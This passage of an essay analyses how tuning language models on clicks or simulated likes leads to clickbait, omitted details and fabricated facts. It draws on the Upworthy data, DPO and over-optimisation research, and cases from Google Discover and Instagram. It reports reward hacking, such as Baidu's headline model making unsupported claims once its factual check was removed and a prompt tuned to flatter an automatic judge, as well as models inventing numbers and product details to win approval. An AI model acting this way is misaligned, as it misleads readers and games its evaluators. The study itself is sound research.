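Clicks measure whether a headline attracts readers, but not what they learn. The best evidence on what readers learn comes from *The Attention-Information Trade-Off* (2026), for which Serra-Garcia hired 149 freelance writers to summarise research on cancer, sleep, vaccines and climate. Each summary had a headline and about three sentences. Some writers could earn a $5 bonus if a reader answered questions correctly, others if a reader chose to read more, and others if a reader thought the summary would be widely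 shared.

Writers paid for accuracy included 4.3 correct pieces of information from the source per summary. Those paid for clicks included about 0.6 fewer and filled the space with material that wasn't in the source, often to make the research seem relevant to the reader. Outright errors were rare and did not increase. Writers paid for shares drew more unsupported conclusions, such as advice to change one's diet based on a correlation, but this result was only marginally significant.

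The summaries written for clicks raised the share of readers who asked for more from 20% to 25%. But readers who saw only the summary scored 5.5 percentage points lower on questions about the research, with the largest drop on questions about whom the researchers had studied. These readers were also more likely to believe that doctors officially recommended the behaviours in the summaries, although that was true only of vaccination.

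People who click can make up for a vague summary by reading the full account, but here too few clicked to offset the loss among those who didn't. The 75% who didn't click scored 5.5 points lower, which reduces the overall average by about 4 points. Summary readers already answered roughly 60% of the questions correctly, so the additional 5% who clicked could gain at most 40 points each, which adds at most 2 points to the overall average. Serra-Garcia found a small overall loss and notes that the balance could differ elsewhere. At Upworthy, nearly 99 of every 100 displays ended without a click, so almost everyone who noticed a headline read nothing else of the story.

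The wording that attracts clicks may differ from the wording that keeps people reading. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) summarises research in which anxious, exciting and hopeful language kept people reading, while sad language discouraged them. At Upworthy, sad language increased clicks and fearful language reduced them. The two studies used different texts and readers, but together they suggest that a model tuned on clicks could learn to write openings that make people stop reading. Clicks may not match satisfaction either. *Urges now, interests later* found that when people choose content for the present, they favour what satisfies an urge and put off what interests them more.

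There is much less evidence on trust. Scacco and Muddiman found that people expected a clearer article from summary headlines than from some curiosity headlines, but this was only their expectation before reading. Serra-Garcia's readers took part in a single session, the Upworthy archive has no records of individual readers, and Park and colleagues left long-term effects to future work. None of these studies can show whether readers come back less often after a headline disappoints them.

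Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's later headlines drew markedly fewer clicks than its early ones, and they think the style may have worked best while it was new. Readers may have grown tired of it or stopped believing it, but the drop may also reflect changes in the site's layout and audience. In March 2015 one of Upworthy's founders apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year", and in 2016 Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to show people fewer headlines of that kind.

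## Why does learning from clicks teach a model clickbait?

The Upworthy archive and similar records from other companies show which of two headlines attracted more clicks. But readers click before they see the article, so a click carries almost no information about whether the headline matches it. A model trained only on clicks learns what attracts people, and the easiest things for it to learn are words and phrases that fit almost any story.

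### One pair of headlines

*Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) gives the example of two headlines from the Upworthy archive for the same article about the death penalty. The headline "$3 Million Is What It Takes For A State To Legally Kill Someone" got 19 clicks from 3,017 views (0.63%). The other gave the execution of innocent people as reason enough to end the death penalty, then finished with "But This?" It got 26 clicks from 2,974 views (0.87%).

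The second headline leaves out the $3 million, and readers have to click to learn what "This" is. Its click-through rate is 38% higher, which Sudhir attributes to the framing. But the whole difference is seven clicks, and that could easily be luck. A standard test divides the gap between the two rates by the gap that chance alone would typically produce:

$$z = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} = \frac{0.00874 - 0.00630}{0.00223} \approx 1.1$$

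Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two click-through rates, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of views, and $p$ is the rate for both headlines combined. Researchers usually want $z$ to be at least 1.96 before they rule out chance. When $z$ is 1.1, two equally attractive headlines would differ by this much or more about 27% of the time. Upworthy would have needed roughly 20,000 views of each headline for a good chance of confirming a real difference of this size.

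This pair's numbers are fairly typical of the archive. *LOLA* (2024), a study of how to find winning headlines, used 17,618 of Upworthy's experiments, and its totals average about 3,600 views and 48 clicks per headline. With that many clicks, one headline would have to beat another by about 45% to pass the test.

Predicting which of two texts will get more clicks is also harder when their click-through rates are close. In *PushGen*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick the more clickable of two phone notifications for the same video on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. It was right for 79% of the pairs with the largest differences in click-through rate and for 70% of those with the smallest.

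The archive is still useful despite its noisy pairs, because random errors favour each kind of wording about equally often and mostly cancel out over thousands of tests. But a model can learn very little from a single pair, so it has to learn from patterns that many pairs share.

### What the training rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, learns from such pairs directly. Training adjusts the model to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average over all the pairs:

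$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta \ln g(y_w) - \beta \ln g(y_l)\big), \qquad g(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

- $x$ is the prompt, which here would be the article and a request for a headline.
- $y_w$ is the headline that won the test, and $y_l$ is the one that lost.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training writes headline $y$ when given $x$. The $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers.
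- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability for the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it was before this training.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training ties the model to the reference model.

The fraction $g(y)$ is the factor by which headline $y$ has become more likely since training began. The loss shrinks as this factor grows for the winning headline relative to the losing one. So training on the death penalty pair would make the "But This?" headline more likely relative to the one with the $3 million. Training adjusts the model most on pairs where it still ranks the losing headline above the winning one.

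The article enters the formula only as $x$, the text the model reads before it writes, and no term compares the headline with the article. The loss would be the same function of the probabilities if the winning headline contained a made-up number. This basic form also leaves out the size of the win, so a lead of seven clicks counts as much as a lead of seven thousand.

As with Meta's ad-writing model, the only protection for accuracy is closeness to the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues show that the best compromise between appeal and closeness has a simple form:

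$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the appeal of headline $y$, estimated from the comparisons. The trained model's probability for a headline is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows with appeal, and a smaller $\beta$ makes that factor grow faster.

Suppose the starting model writes an accurate title 20 times as often as a vague one, and readers prefer the vague title in 60% of comparisons between the two. The formula multiplies the odds of the vague title by $(0.6/0.4)^{1/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 1, the accurate title remains about 13 times as likely as the vague one. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor is about 58, so readers' mild preference makes the vague title nearly three times as likely as the accurate one.

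In practice, training may keep the model less close to the starting model than this example suggests. The example assumes many comparisons of the same two titles, but a headline test usually records only one winner per pair, which looks like a 100% win rate. The loss then keeps shrinking however far training pushes the two headlines' probabilities apart. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports an argument that DPO therefore doesn't effectively limit drift from the starting model, although a larger $\beta$ still reduced the drift in the paper's own experiments.

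### Words that fit any story

Phrases like "But This?" could follow almost any headline, so if they win even slightly more often than they lose, their effect adds up over thousands of pairs. Facts like "$3 million" differ from article to article, so learning to use or avoid one would not help the model with the next article.

Wang, Sudhir and Zhou measured what a model learns from clicks. They first described the work in *Why it Works* (2025), and the figures here come from its latest version, *From What Works to Why It Works*, which covers 23,437 A/B-tested headlines. They added the articles' text to Upworthy's records and trained a model on the test results. The word "shocking" appeared in 0.7% of the model's headlines before this tuning and in 43.7% after standard tuning.

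Hyperbole in general also increased, and the vocabulary narrowed. According to Sudhir's slides, standard DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common, and the tuned model overused five words in particular while many rarer words disappeared.

Even a modest preference for "shocking" among readers could produce this jump. By the formula above, with a $\beta$ of 0.1, it would occur if a headline with the word beat an otherwise identical one in about 62% of comparisons, though the team may have used a different setting. The tests can't show how readers would react to a site where almost half the headlines use the word, because each test compared only a few headlines for one story. The word could easily stop attracting clicks if a model used it that often.

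Weaker models seem to rely more on simple patterns. When Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues used DPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, the smallest model relied much more on length, one of the simplest features of a text, than the larger ones did. Models also relied more on length when training let them drift less from the starting model. A large $\beta$ limits how much the model changes, but may therefore direct more of that change towards crude features.

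The pattern a model learns depends on the audience. On Kuaishou, Bie and colleagues found that idols' names and specific numbers often raised clicks substantially. A model tuned on those clicks might add a name or number that the video doesn't support. That would be fabrication, the opposite of leaving out the $3 million. The team explored both DPO and reinforcement learning for writing notifications, but because of this risk they trained the writer only to imitate good examples and used a click-trained model to choose among the drafts. They don't report how often invented details appeared.

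### Teaching the model why headlines work

Wang and colleagues argue that test results show a model which headlines did well but not why, so it learns to rely on surface features such as the word "shocking". Their remedy is to give the model good explanations along with the same test results. This also tests their diagnosis, because the model should produce less clickbait if they are right.

The explanations come from the A/B tests. A language model built for step-by-step reasoning reads small batches of headline pairs and hypothesizes why the winners won. It might suggest that the winners create a curiosity gap, present the story through a protagonist, or include specifics that matter to the audience.

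Many such hypotheses will fit a few pairs by accident, so the team checks how each one affects the quality of generated headlines across the full training data. They then search combinations of the surviving hypotheses for the set that works best together, and condition the tuning on that set, written as a structured block of text. In their account, $\beta$ limits how far the model moves from its starting point, and the block of hypotheses limits the direction in which it moves.

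This may help because the block gives the model another way to explain the wins. A model that can make a headline more appealing by putting a person at the centre of the story can rely less on the word "shocking".

Human evaluators preferred the headlines from this method 38% of the time, against 31.5% for standard tuning, and favoured neither in the remaining judgements. The difference is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Clickbait, hyperbole and the narrowing of vocabulary all decreased, although the training didn't target any of them directly. The gains were largest when training data was scarce, which fits the diagnosis, because accidental patterns should mislead a model most when it has few pairs to learn from.

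*From What Works to Why It Works* also compares its method with others, which matters because any sensible advice in the prompt might have had the same effect. The alternatives were human expertise, a language model's own untested ideas, four existing systems for generating hypotheses and a direct penalty for clickbait. The paper reports that none of these improved every measure at once. A model penalised for familiar clickbait is still rewarded for wording that attracts clicks, so it may find other tricks or become dull.

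This evidence supports the diagnosis reasonably well for clickbait. But less clickbait doesn't mean that more facts survive, and the reported results don't include a count of retained facts. One of the team's example hypotheses is the curiosity gap, which a model could follow by leaving out the $3 million. The "But This?" headline omits that figure, even though it doesn't use the word "shocking" and has hardly any hyperbole.

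### When a higher score means a worse headline

The jump in "shocking" is an example of a general problem called over-optimisation. A reward that estimates quality fairly well can become a poor estimate once a model is trained hard enough to raise it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this carefully. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, then optimised a language model's answers to score well on the smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

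For the method of writing several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score, the true gain followed this curve:

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the drift from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on such things as the size of the reward model. The gain is greatest at $d = a/2b$. At twice that distance it has vanished, and beyond it the answers are worse than if nobody had optimised them. In their experiments with reinforcement learning, a penalty on drift didn't make the compromise any better. It had much the same effect as stopping the training early.

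*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small numerical example that helps to explain the rise and fall. It involves three possible outputs, which could be three headlines for one article:

| Headline | Chance at the start | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that C has a lot of. The model usually writes headlines A and B, and the reward favours the better of the two. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the formula for the trained model raises A's share to 77% and average quality from 0.74 to 0.82. But with a $\beta$ of 0.005, C's share rises to 69% and average quality falls to 0.55. The reward was flawed from the start, but this hardly mattered while C was rare. The word "shocking" was similarly rare before the tuning, appearing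 in 0.7% of headlines.

DPO has the same problem, even though it has no separate reward model. In experiments by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, GPT-4 compared trained models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. As the models drifted further from the starting model, their win rate rose and then fell. Models with a loose limit on drift did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

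More data helps less than one might expect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the true gain can't exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{D,\; \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $D$ is the allowed drift, $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and $s$ measures how much the answers vary in quality. Once $D$ is larger than the logarithm, further drift can't raise the ceiling, though it can still let the model exploit the reward's errors. The logarithm grows so slowly that, if $p$ is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data only about 37%. In experiments over that range, again with a large model in place of people, the best true scores followed the predicted curve closely. So a publisher with ten times as many headline tests shouldn't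 expect to tune its model much harder.

Over-optimisation can also happen without retraining. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), revising the prompt of a defect-finding system raised the share of explanations that an automatic judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects hadn't changed. Choosing the highest-scoring of many drafts can also exploit a flawed score, since a larger pool is more likely to contain a rare draft like C.

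Wahi also points out that an imperfect reward doesn't always lead to a decline. If a reward is too high by the same amount for every headline, it still ranks them correctly. The harm comes from errors that favour particular wording the model can produce.

A recent experiment shows the harm in headline writing itself. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, trained a model at the Chinese internet company Baidu to write headlines for a content feed with over 100 million daily users. Their reward combined predicted clicks with several other terms, including a check that the headline was safe and factually consistent with its source. They then trained a version without that check:

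| Version | Predicted click score | Support from the source |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 9.16 | 75.66 |
| Full reward | 11.38 | 80.17 |
| Reward without the check | 12.79 | 47.32 |

The last column is an automatic estimate of how well the source text supports the headlines. Without the check, the model got a higher click score and made far more unsupported claims. Chen and colleagues call this reward hacking and describe the results as clickbait or hallucinations.

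This is stronger evidence of cause than the transport-card title, because the versions with and without the check differ only in that part of the reward. But predicted clicks may not be the only cause, since the reward also gave points for differing from the original title, which could have pulled the model away from the source too. And a headline that left out the $3 million could still get a good support score.

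### Other reasons a detail may disappear

Some facts would be lost even without training on clicks, most obviously because a strict length limit leaves no room for them. But length doesn't explain the clearest cases so far. In English translation, the Kansai title that lost the transport card has 67 characters, while the creator's warning about buying the wrong card has 60. The "But This?" headline has 17 words, four more than the headline with the $3 million. A limit also doesn't determine which facts the model drops. If the reward favours clicks, the model may use the space for "check out the guide now" and leave out the card.

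In the Baidu system, the click predictor takes character length into account, and the reward has a separate term for length. A model trained this way might shorten a title even when the platform allows a longer one.

Another possible cause is a general tendency towards vague phrasing. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models of the kind used to train chatbots. They had a language model rewrite answers to research questions to be vaguer, trying to keep everything else the same. The reward models' choices disagreed with the majority of human judges more than half the time, and the reward models chose the vague version much more often than people did. These reward models had learned from general comparisons of chatbot answers, not from click-through rates. A chatbot trained with one of them could therefore prefer "an allergen" to "almonds"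 before anyone tunes it for engagement. The answers in this experiment were much longer than titles, though, so the effect on titles may be smaller.

General-purpose models also add unsupported material. Chen and colleagues ran three much larger models on the same headline task without tuning them on clicks, and the models' support scores ranged from 62 to 83. The lowest score is far below the fully trained Baidu model's 80, so a low score for a title tool isn't enough to show that clicks are responsible. But all three models did clearly better than the model trained without the check, which scored 47.

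Unlike clickbait, vague phrasing can reduce clicks. Chen and colleagues argue that plain imitation leads to safe, generic headlines. In their live test, the version trained only by imitation got 1.5% fewer clicks than the original headlines. A model that tends to drop details may therefore lose clicks, and training on clicks might even correct this tendency where the details attract readers, as it could on Kuaishou.

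The strongest rival explanation is probably the instruction in the prompt. To create examples of clickbait, Aperstein and colleagues had a language model rewrite neutral news headlines using particular engagement tactics. This required no click data because the model could already imitate clickbait. A service that asks for a more engaging title may unintentionally get some of the same tactics.

The prompt's effect seems to depend on the instruction it contains. Sudhir reports that prompting alone doesn't usually produce engaging headlines, and that the untuned model in the Upworthy study scored only 12–25% for catchiness. That model also used "shocking" in fewer than one headline in a hundred. If the team gave the model the same instruction before and after tuning, as one would expect in such a comparison, the instruction can't explain the rise to 43.7%. The effects of tuning and prompting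 can also add up, because a model tuned to favour "shocking" may still receive a prompt to make the title more engaging.

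## How much accuracy is lost, in experiments and in live products?

An experiment has to give a model the same instructions before and after training to separate the effect of tuning from that of the prompt. El and Zou did this in *Moloch's Bargain*. After learning from a simulated audience, one of their two models invented numbers almost three times as often, while the other seemed to invent them slightly less often. Live products provide many more examples of lost or false details, but there is much less evidence of what caused them.

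### Learning from simulated likes

In the social media part of the experiment, El and Zou prompted a model to read a news article and write a post about it "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". They used 1,024 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail for training and another 1,024 for testing. They tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each has about 8 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards.

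No real person took part in the training. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and another was the embittered actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. For each article, the training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two posts, with some reasoning before each.
2. Each character read both posts, gave its thoughts on them and chose one to like.
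3. The model learned to imitate the post with more votes, together with the reasoning that led to it. The team discarded the other post.

El and Zou call this rejection fine-tuning. They also tried a method of their own, text feedback, in which the model additionally learns to predict what each character thought of the two posts. A vote shows only which post won, but a comment may show that the opening was gripping and the ending dull. For one article, text feedback minimises

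$$-\ln \pi_\theta(m_w \mid a)\;-\;\lambda \sum_{i=1}^{20} \ln \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

Here $a$ is the article, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two posts, $m_w$ is the winner, $t_i$ is the comment from character $i$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to a text. The number $\lambda$, which the team set to 1, controls how much the comments count. Without the second term, the formula describes rejection fine-tuning.

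As in DPO, nothing in the formula compares the winning post with the article. The characters couldn't compare them either, because they saw only the two posts. An invented number would lose votes only if the characters found it implausible or off-putting.

### Two models, opposite results

El and Zou then had each trained model and its untrained version write competing posts about the test articles, which the same kind of simulated audience judged. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked each post for numbers that were not in the article.

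| Model | Training | Contests won against untrained self | Posts with an unsupported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | – | 1.66% |
| Qwen | Rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 3.97% |
| Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 4.79% |
| Llama | None | – | 7.78% |
| Llama | Rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 6.64% |
| Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 5.53% |

Both models became more popular, but Qwen became less accurate, while Llama, if anything, became more accurate. El and Zou call the unsupported numbers disinformation, which usually implies intent to deceive, but this experiment didn't test for intent.

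The paper's summary reports a 188.6% relative increase for Qwen under text feedback. The number of posts with a flagged number nearly tripled, from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49. In absolute terms, this is a rise of 3.13 percentage points, and more than 95% of posts still had no flagged number.

A relative change also doesn't show where a model started. After training, Qwen still had fewer flagged posts than Llama had before or after its own training, so Qwen remained the more accurate model, at least by this measure.

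Averages of relative changes can mislead even more. El and Zou average the four changes in the table to get an increase of 71.1%, but Qwen's changes dominate that average because its starting rate was so low. Averaging the rates instead gives an increase of only about 11%, from 4.7% of posts with an unsupported number for the untrained models to 5.2% for the trained ones.

### The death toll in Quetta

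One of the test articles reported a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan, that killed at least 78 people. The untrained model's post mentioned a deadly explosion "injuring many" but gave no death toll. After rejection fine-tuning, the model correctly wrote that the blast had left "at least 78 people dead and 180 injured". After text feedback, it wrote "killing 80 and injuring 180".

Here the untrained model left out the most important number, and training on likes restored it. The change from 78 to 80 might be rounding, but the post presents 80 as an exact count. El and Zou argue that small distortions like this matter when people are following a crisis.

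The example also suggests a less alarming explanation for Qwen's results. The trained model may make more errors only because it includes numbers in more posts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the untrained model's posts contain a number and 8% of those posts get it wrong, so 1.6% of all posts have an error. If training raises the share of posts with numbers to 60% and 8% of those are still wrong, 4.8% of all posts will have an error. These totals are close to Qwen's, but in this case training would have added far more correct numbers than false ones.

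El and Zou don't report how many posts contained numbers, so their results can't show whether Qwen got a larger share of its numbers wrong or just used more numbers. The first problem calls for penalizing the model's errors, while the second mostly calls for someone to check the numbers before publication.

### What the checker missed

The checker tested whether a post introduced "numbers, statistics, or any quantitative claims" that the source text did not explicitly contain. A post could pass with the wrong city, an invented quotation, or a real number attached to the wrong fact. A post might also fail for giving a correct total, such as 78 deaths when the article reported 40 in one town and 38 in another, because the article didn't contain that number.

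This measure also doesn't count omissions as errors. The untrained model's Quetta post had no errors by this measure, and neither would the *RedOne 2.0* title that left out the transport card. So we can't tell from the experiment whether training on likes makes a model drop more details.

People checked 20 of the social media posts, ten that the checker had flagged and ten that it hadn't, and agreed with its results on 18. However, one of the unflagged posts contained an unsupported number. Ten posts are far too few to show whether that rate is typical, but if it were, undetected errors would greatly outnumber detected ones, because the checker left well over 90% of posts unflagged.

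### A different simulated audience

El and Zou repeated the experiment with characters described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in the city or the country, rather than by a biography. The changes in accuracy were smaller and less consistent.

| Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.70% | 2.38% | 4.79% |
| Llama | 5.86% | 4.39% | 5.66% |

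Only Qwen trained with text feedback produced more unsupported numbers than untrained Qwen, as it had in the first experiment. El and Zou conclude that the effect on disinformation depends on how they describe the audience. They suggest that some rhetoric may appeal to people with a particular worldview or life experience, which a biography conveys but a list of demographic facts doesn't.

Part of the difference may be noise. The untrained Qwen model had an unsupported number in 1.66% of its posts in the first experiment and 2.70% in the second. For Llama, the rates were 7.78% and 5.86%. Neither model had yet been trained on audience feedback, so these gaps must have another cause, such as a fresh batch of posts. Llama's apparent improvement of 2.25 percentage points in the first experiment is only slightly larger than the 1.92-point gap between its two untrained results, so it is weak evidence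 that training on likes made Llama more accurate.

Qwen's increase with text feedback is more convincing. It appeared with both audiences, and the increases of 3.13 and 2.09 points were two to three times the gap between Qwen's untrained results. But the team appears to have trained each version only once per audience. The figures are averages over three runs of the checker, which show how consistent the checker is but not how much the results might vary if the training were repeated.

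The experiment also lacks a version trained on posts picked at random, so we can't be sure that the characters' preferences caused Qwen's extra errors. Any training on its own posts might have made the model a little less accurate.

### Sales pitches and campaign speeches

The other two parts of the experiment had the same design. In one, the models wrote sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronics, and in the other, campaign speeches from the biographies of candidates for Congress. These are the results with the first audience:

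| Measure | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitches with misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Pitches with misrepresentation | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Speeches with an unsupported number | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Speeches with an unsupported number | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |

All eight rates were higher after training. With the second audience, misrepresentation in sales pitches again rose in all four cases, but the changes for speeches averaged zero.

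Qwen's increase from 0.91% to 1.43% is small, though, at about five more pitches with misrepresentation out of 1,024. Qwen also won only 50.1% and 50.5% of its sales contests after training, so the extra misrepresentation hardly helped it sell. This makes it less likely that the model learned to misrepresent because doing so increased sales.

One pitch was for a protective case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model didn't mention the case's material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback, to "soft and flexible silicone material". Silicone isn't in the product description. As with the Quetta post, training made the text more specific. Training for appeal can make a model's writing vaguer, as in the Kansai title, but it can also lead the model to add details that sound good, whether or not they are in the source.

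El and Zou tested only the sales task on real people. They showed participants 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one from the untrained Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback, and asked which made them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description 520 times out of 925 (56.2%), and the simulated shoppers had chosen it 55.9% of the time. This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can stand in for real ones in this task. It doesn't show that real readers would like the posts with wrong death tolls, and El and Zou point out that real users may know enough to penalise an invented fact.

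The losses here are much smaller than those of Baidu's headline model without its factual check. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and the training also differed. Baidu trained its model with reinforcement learning on a predicted click score. El and Zou's models learned to imitate the better of two drafts in a single pass through the data, and their prompt asked for faithfulness throughout. A company that optimised harder for engagement might see larger losses.

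### Google's headlines in Discover

Errors in live products are easy to find, but none of the cases below shows that an engagement reward caused them. Google and Meta told reporters what their generated titles are for, but did not describe training a model on clicks. The cases are still useful as examples of what readers see.

Google (2025) announced in October that Discover would show brief AI previews of trending topics, with links to articles, in the United States, South Korea and India. In early December, Android Authority (2025) reported that AI-written titles were replacing news headlines in the feed. Google called this a "small UI experiment", but it was a permanent feature by late January 2026.

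Reporters collected some bad examples:

| What the article reported | Google's headline |
|---|---|
| Valve's Steam Machine looks like a console but won't have a console's price | "Steam Machine price revealed" |
| One AMD graphics card outsold a whole series of Nvidia cards at a German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" |
| A 25-watt wireless charger is barely faster than the "slower" kind | "Qi2 slows older Pixels" |
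| Amazon shipped a graphics card after the buyer had cancelled the order | "Free GPU & Amazon Scams" |
| The opposite of Google's headline | "US reverses foreign drone ban" |

The first two come from The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed*, and the drone headline comes from Columbia Journalism Review. The others come from 9to5Google's *Google Discover makes messy AI headlines a ‘feature’ because they ‘perform well’*, which also mentions a headline about the wrong product.

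Only the AMD headline, of the five, is arguably true, but it exaggerates by leaving out the retailer, which makes a result from one German shop look like a victory in the whole market. The Steam Machine headline advertises a price that the article didn't include. The Decoder points out that this kind of clickbait violates Google's own rules for Discover.

Google replied that the headline "is not a rewrite of an individual article headline" but belongs to an overview of a topic and reflects information from a range of sites. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) reports that a card for a trending topic shows the icons of up to three outlets and a label such as "Android Authority +11". Tapping the headline opens an AI-generated summary, and tapping the label opens a list of the articles with their original headlines. But tapping the large picture opens the story from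 the first outlet on the card.

The reply is partly right. A headline based on twelve articles can't keep every important detail from each, and a detail from one article may not matter to the topic as a whole. A fair test would compare the headline with all twelve. But Columbia Journalism Review found that these headlines often link to just one story. A reader who taps the picture under "US reverses foreign drone ban" and finds an article reporting the opposite has been misled, even if the model used many other sources.

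That reader may also blame the outlet and trust it less, though nobody there wrote or approved the headline. The cards look much like ordinary news items, and 9to5Google found that the notice about AI mistakes appeared only after users tapped "See more".

Google said it kept the feature because it "performs well for user satisfaction". It did not explain how it measures satisfaction, which could include clicks, survey answers or something else. Unlike a reward that favours particular headlines, a decision to keep the whole feature can't teach a model to write "price revealed". But it can preserve a feature whose mistakes most people never notice, because a reader who scrolls past a false headline has no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

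The examples also don't show how common such errors are, because reporters noticed and shared the worst ones, often about their own articles. 9to5Google also gives a better example, a concise headline about a fault in Google Home's lights, but it still wrongly implied that a fix was available.

Since January, Google seems to have moved towards more AI text in Discover. In June, Tobitt (2026) reported in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* that Google appeared to be grouping publishers' related stories under a prominent AI summary. By October, Google was recruiting teams to generate and recommend AI content for the feed, according to job listings that Southern (2026) described in *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover*. In late November, Southern (2026) described in *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* an internal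 roadmap for an AI-driven feed that could tell people about events before anyone has published an article on them. These reports don't confirm that the January headlines still exist in the same form. But if Google follows that roadmap, there will be no original article for some of its headlines to match.

### The headline test in Google Search

Google's test in ordinary search results, which became public in March 2026, was smaller. Besides the Copilot headline, Google changed the headline of a Verge review of an AI tool whose makers promised it could help people "cheat on everything". The original headline said that "it didn't help me cheat on anything", but Google's version was just "'Cheat on everything' AI tool".

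The new title omits the review's verdict. A check for invented claims would miss this, because every word of the new title is in the old one. heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) observed that a clear criticism of the tool now read more like marketing for it. Gruber (2026) quotes The Verge's complaint that the result sounded like an endorsement of "a product we do not recommend at all".

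Of these cases, the search test comes closest to engagement tuning. 9to5Google's *Google Search test replaces headlines and website titles with AI* reports that Google told The Verge it aimed at "better matching titles to users' queries and facilitating engagement with web content". But matching titles to queries could explain the lost verdict by itself, because someone looking for the tool would probably type its slogan, and a title consisting only of the slogan closely matches that search.

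The change may also be less new than it seemed. Pixel Envy's *In a ‘Test’, Google Is Automatically Rewriting News Headlines* says that Google has altered titles in search results for years. It cites a Search Engine Land report that in the first quarter of 2025 Google changed 76% of title tags, the titles that web pages supply in their code. Many such changes are presumably harmless. Google has long used automated systems to make them, so a distorted title in search results may not come from a language model, let alone one tuned for clicks.

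Google does not seem to have expanded the test, which it described as small and narrow. When heise online searched from Germany on 22 March, two of the affected articles appeared with their original headlines. Google told The Verge that if it launched something based on the test, it would not use a generative model. In April it told Columbia Journalism Review that it had no plans to roll the feature out, though it would run similar experiments in future.

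### Instagram's titles for search engines

404 Media reported in *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts* that Instagram was adding generated headlines to people's posts without telling them. (SEO, or search engine optimisation, means adapting a page to rank higher in search results.) The headlines were in each page's code, so they appeared in Google's results but not on Instagram, and many users would never have seen them.

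The novelist Jeff VanderMeer posted an untitled video of a rabbit eating a banana, and Instagram gave it the title "Meet the Bunny Who Loves Eating Bananas, A Nutritious Snack For Your Pet". Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts*, which repeats the example, gives no indication that VanderMeer had recommended bananas for pets. Instagram also gave a library's post advertising a reading of one of his books a title inviting people to join him "on a Thrilling Beachside Adventure".

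The clearest factual error was in a description, not a title. An Engadget editor had posted about Bloomhunter, a board game he had designed. The generated description called it Floramino, which is the name of someone else's video game, and said that "the demo looks fun".

These mistakes are worse for the person who made the post than a bad headline in a news feed, because the text appears to be their own. According to Engadget, users could prevent them only by removing their posts from search engines. Meta said the titles help people "better understand the content that was shared" and may not always be accurate.

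404 Media thought the purpose was to make Instagram posts rank higher on Google. That would bring more visitors, so it counts as pursuing engagement in a broad sense. But the model could have picked up this style from web marketing in its training data, and confusing two games about flowers is an ordinary mistake for a language model. It is hard to see how training on clicks could have made it favor Floramino.

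### AI writing on LinkedIn

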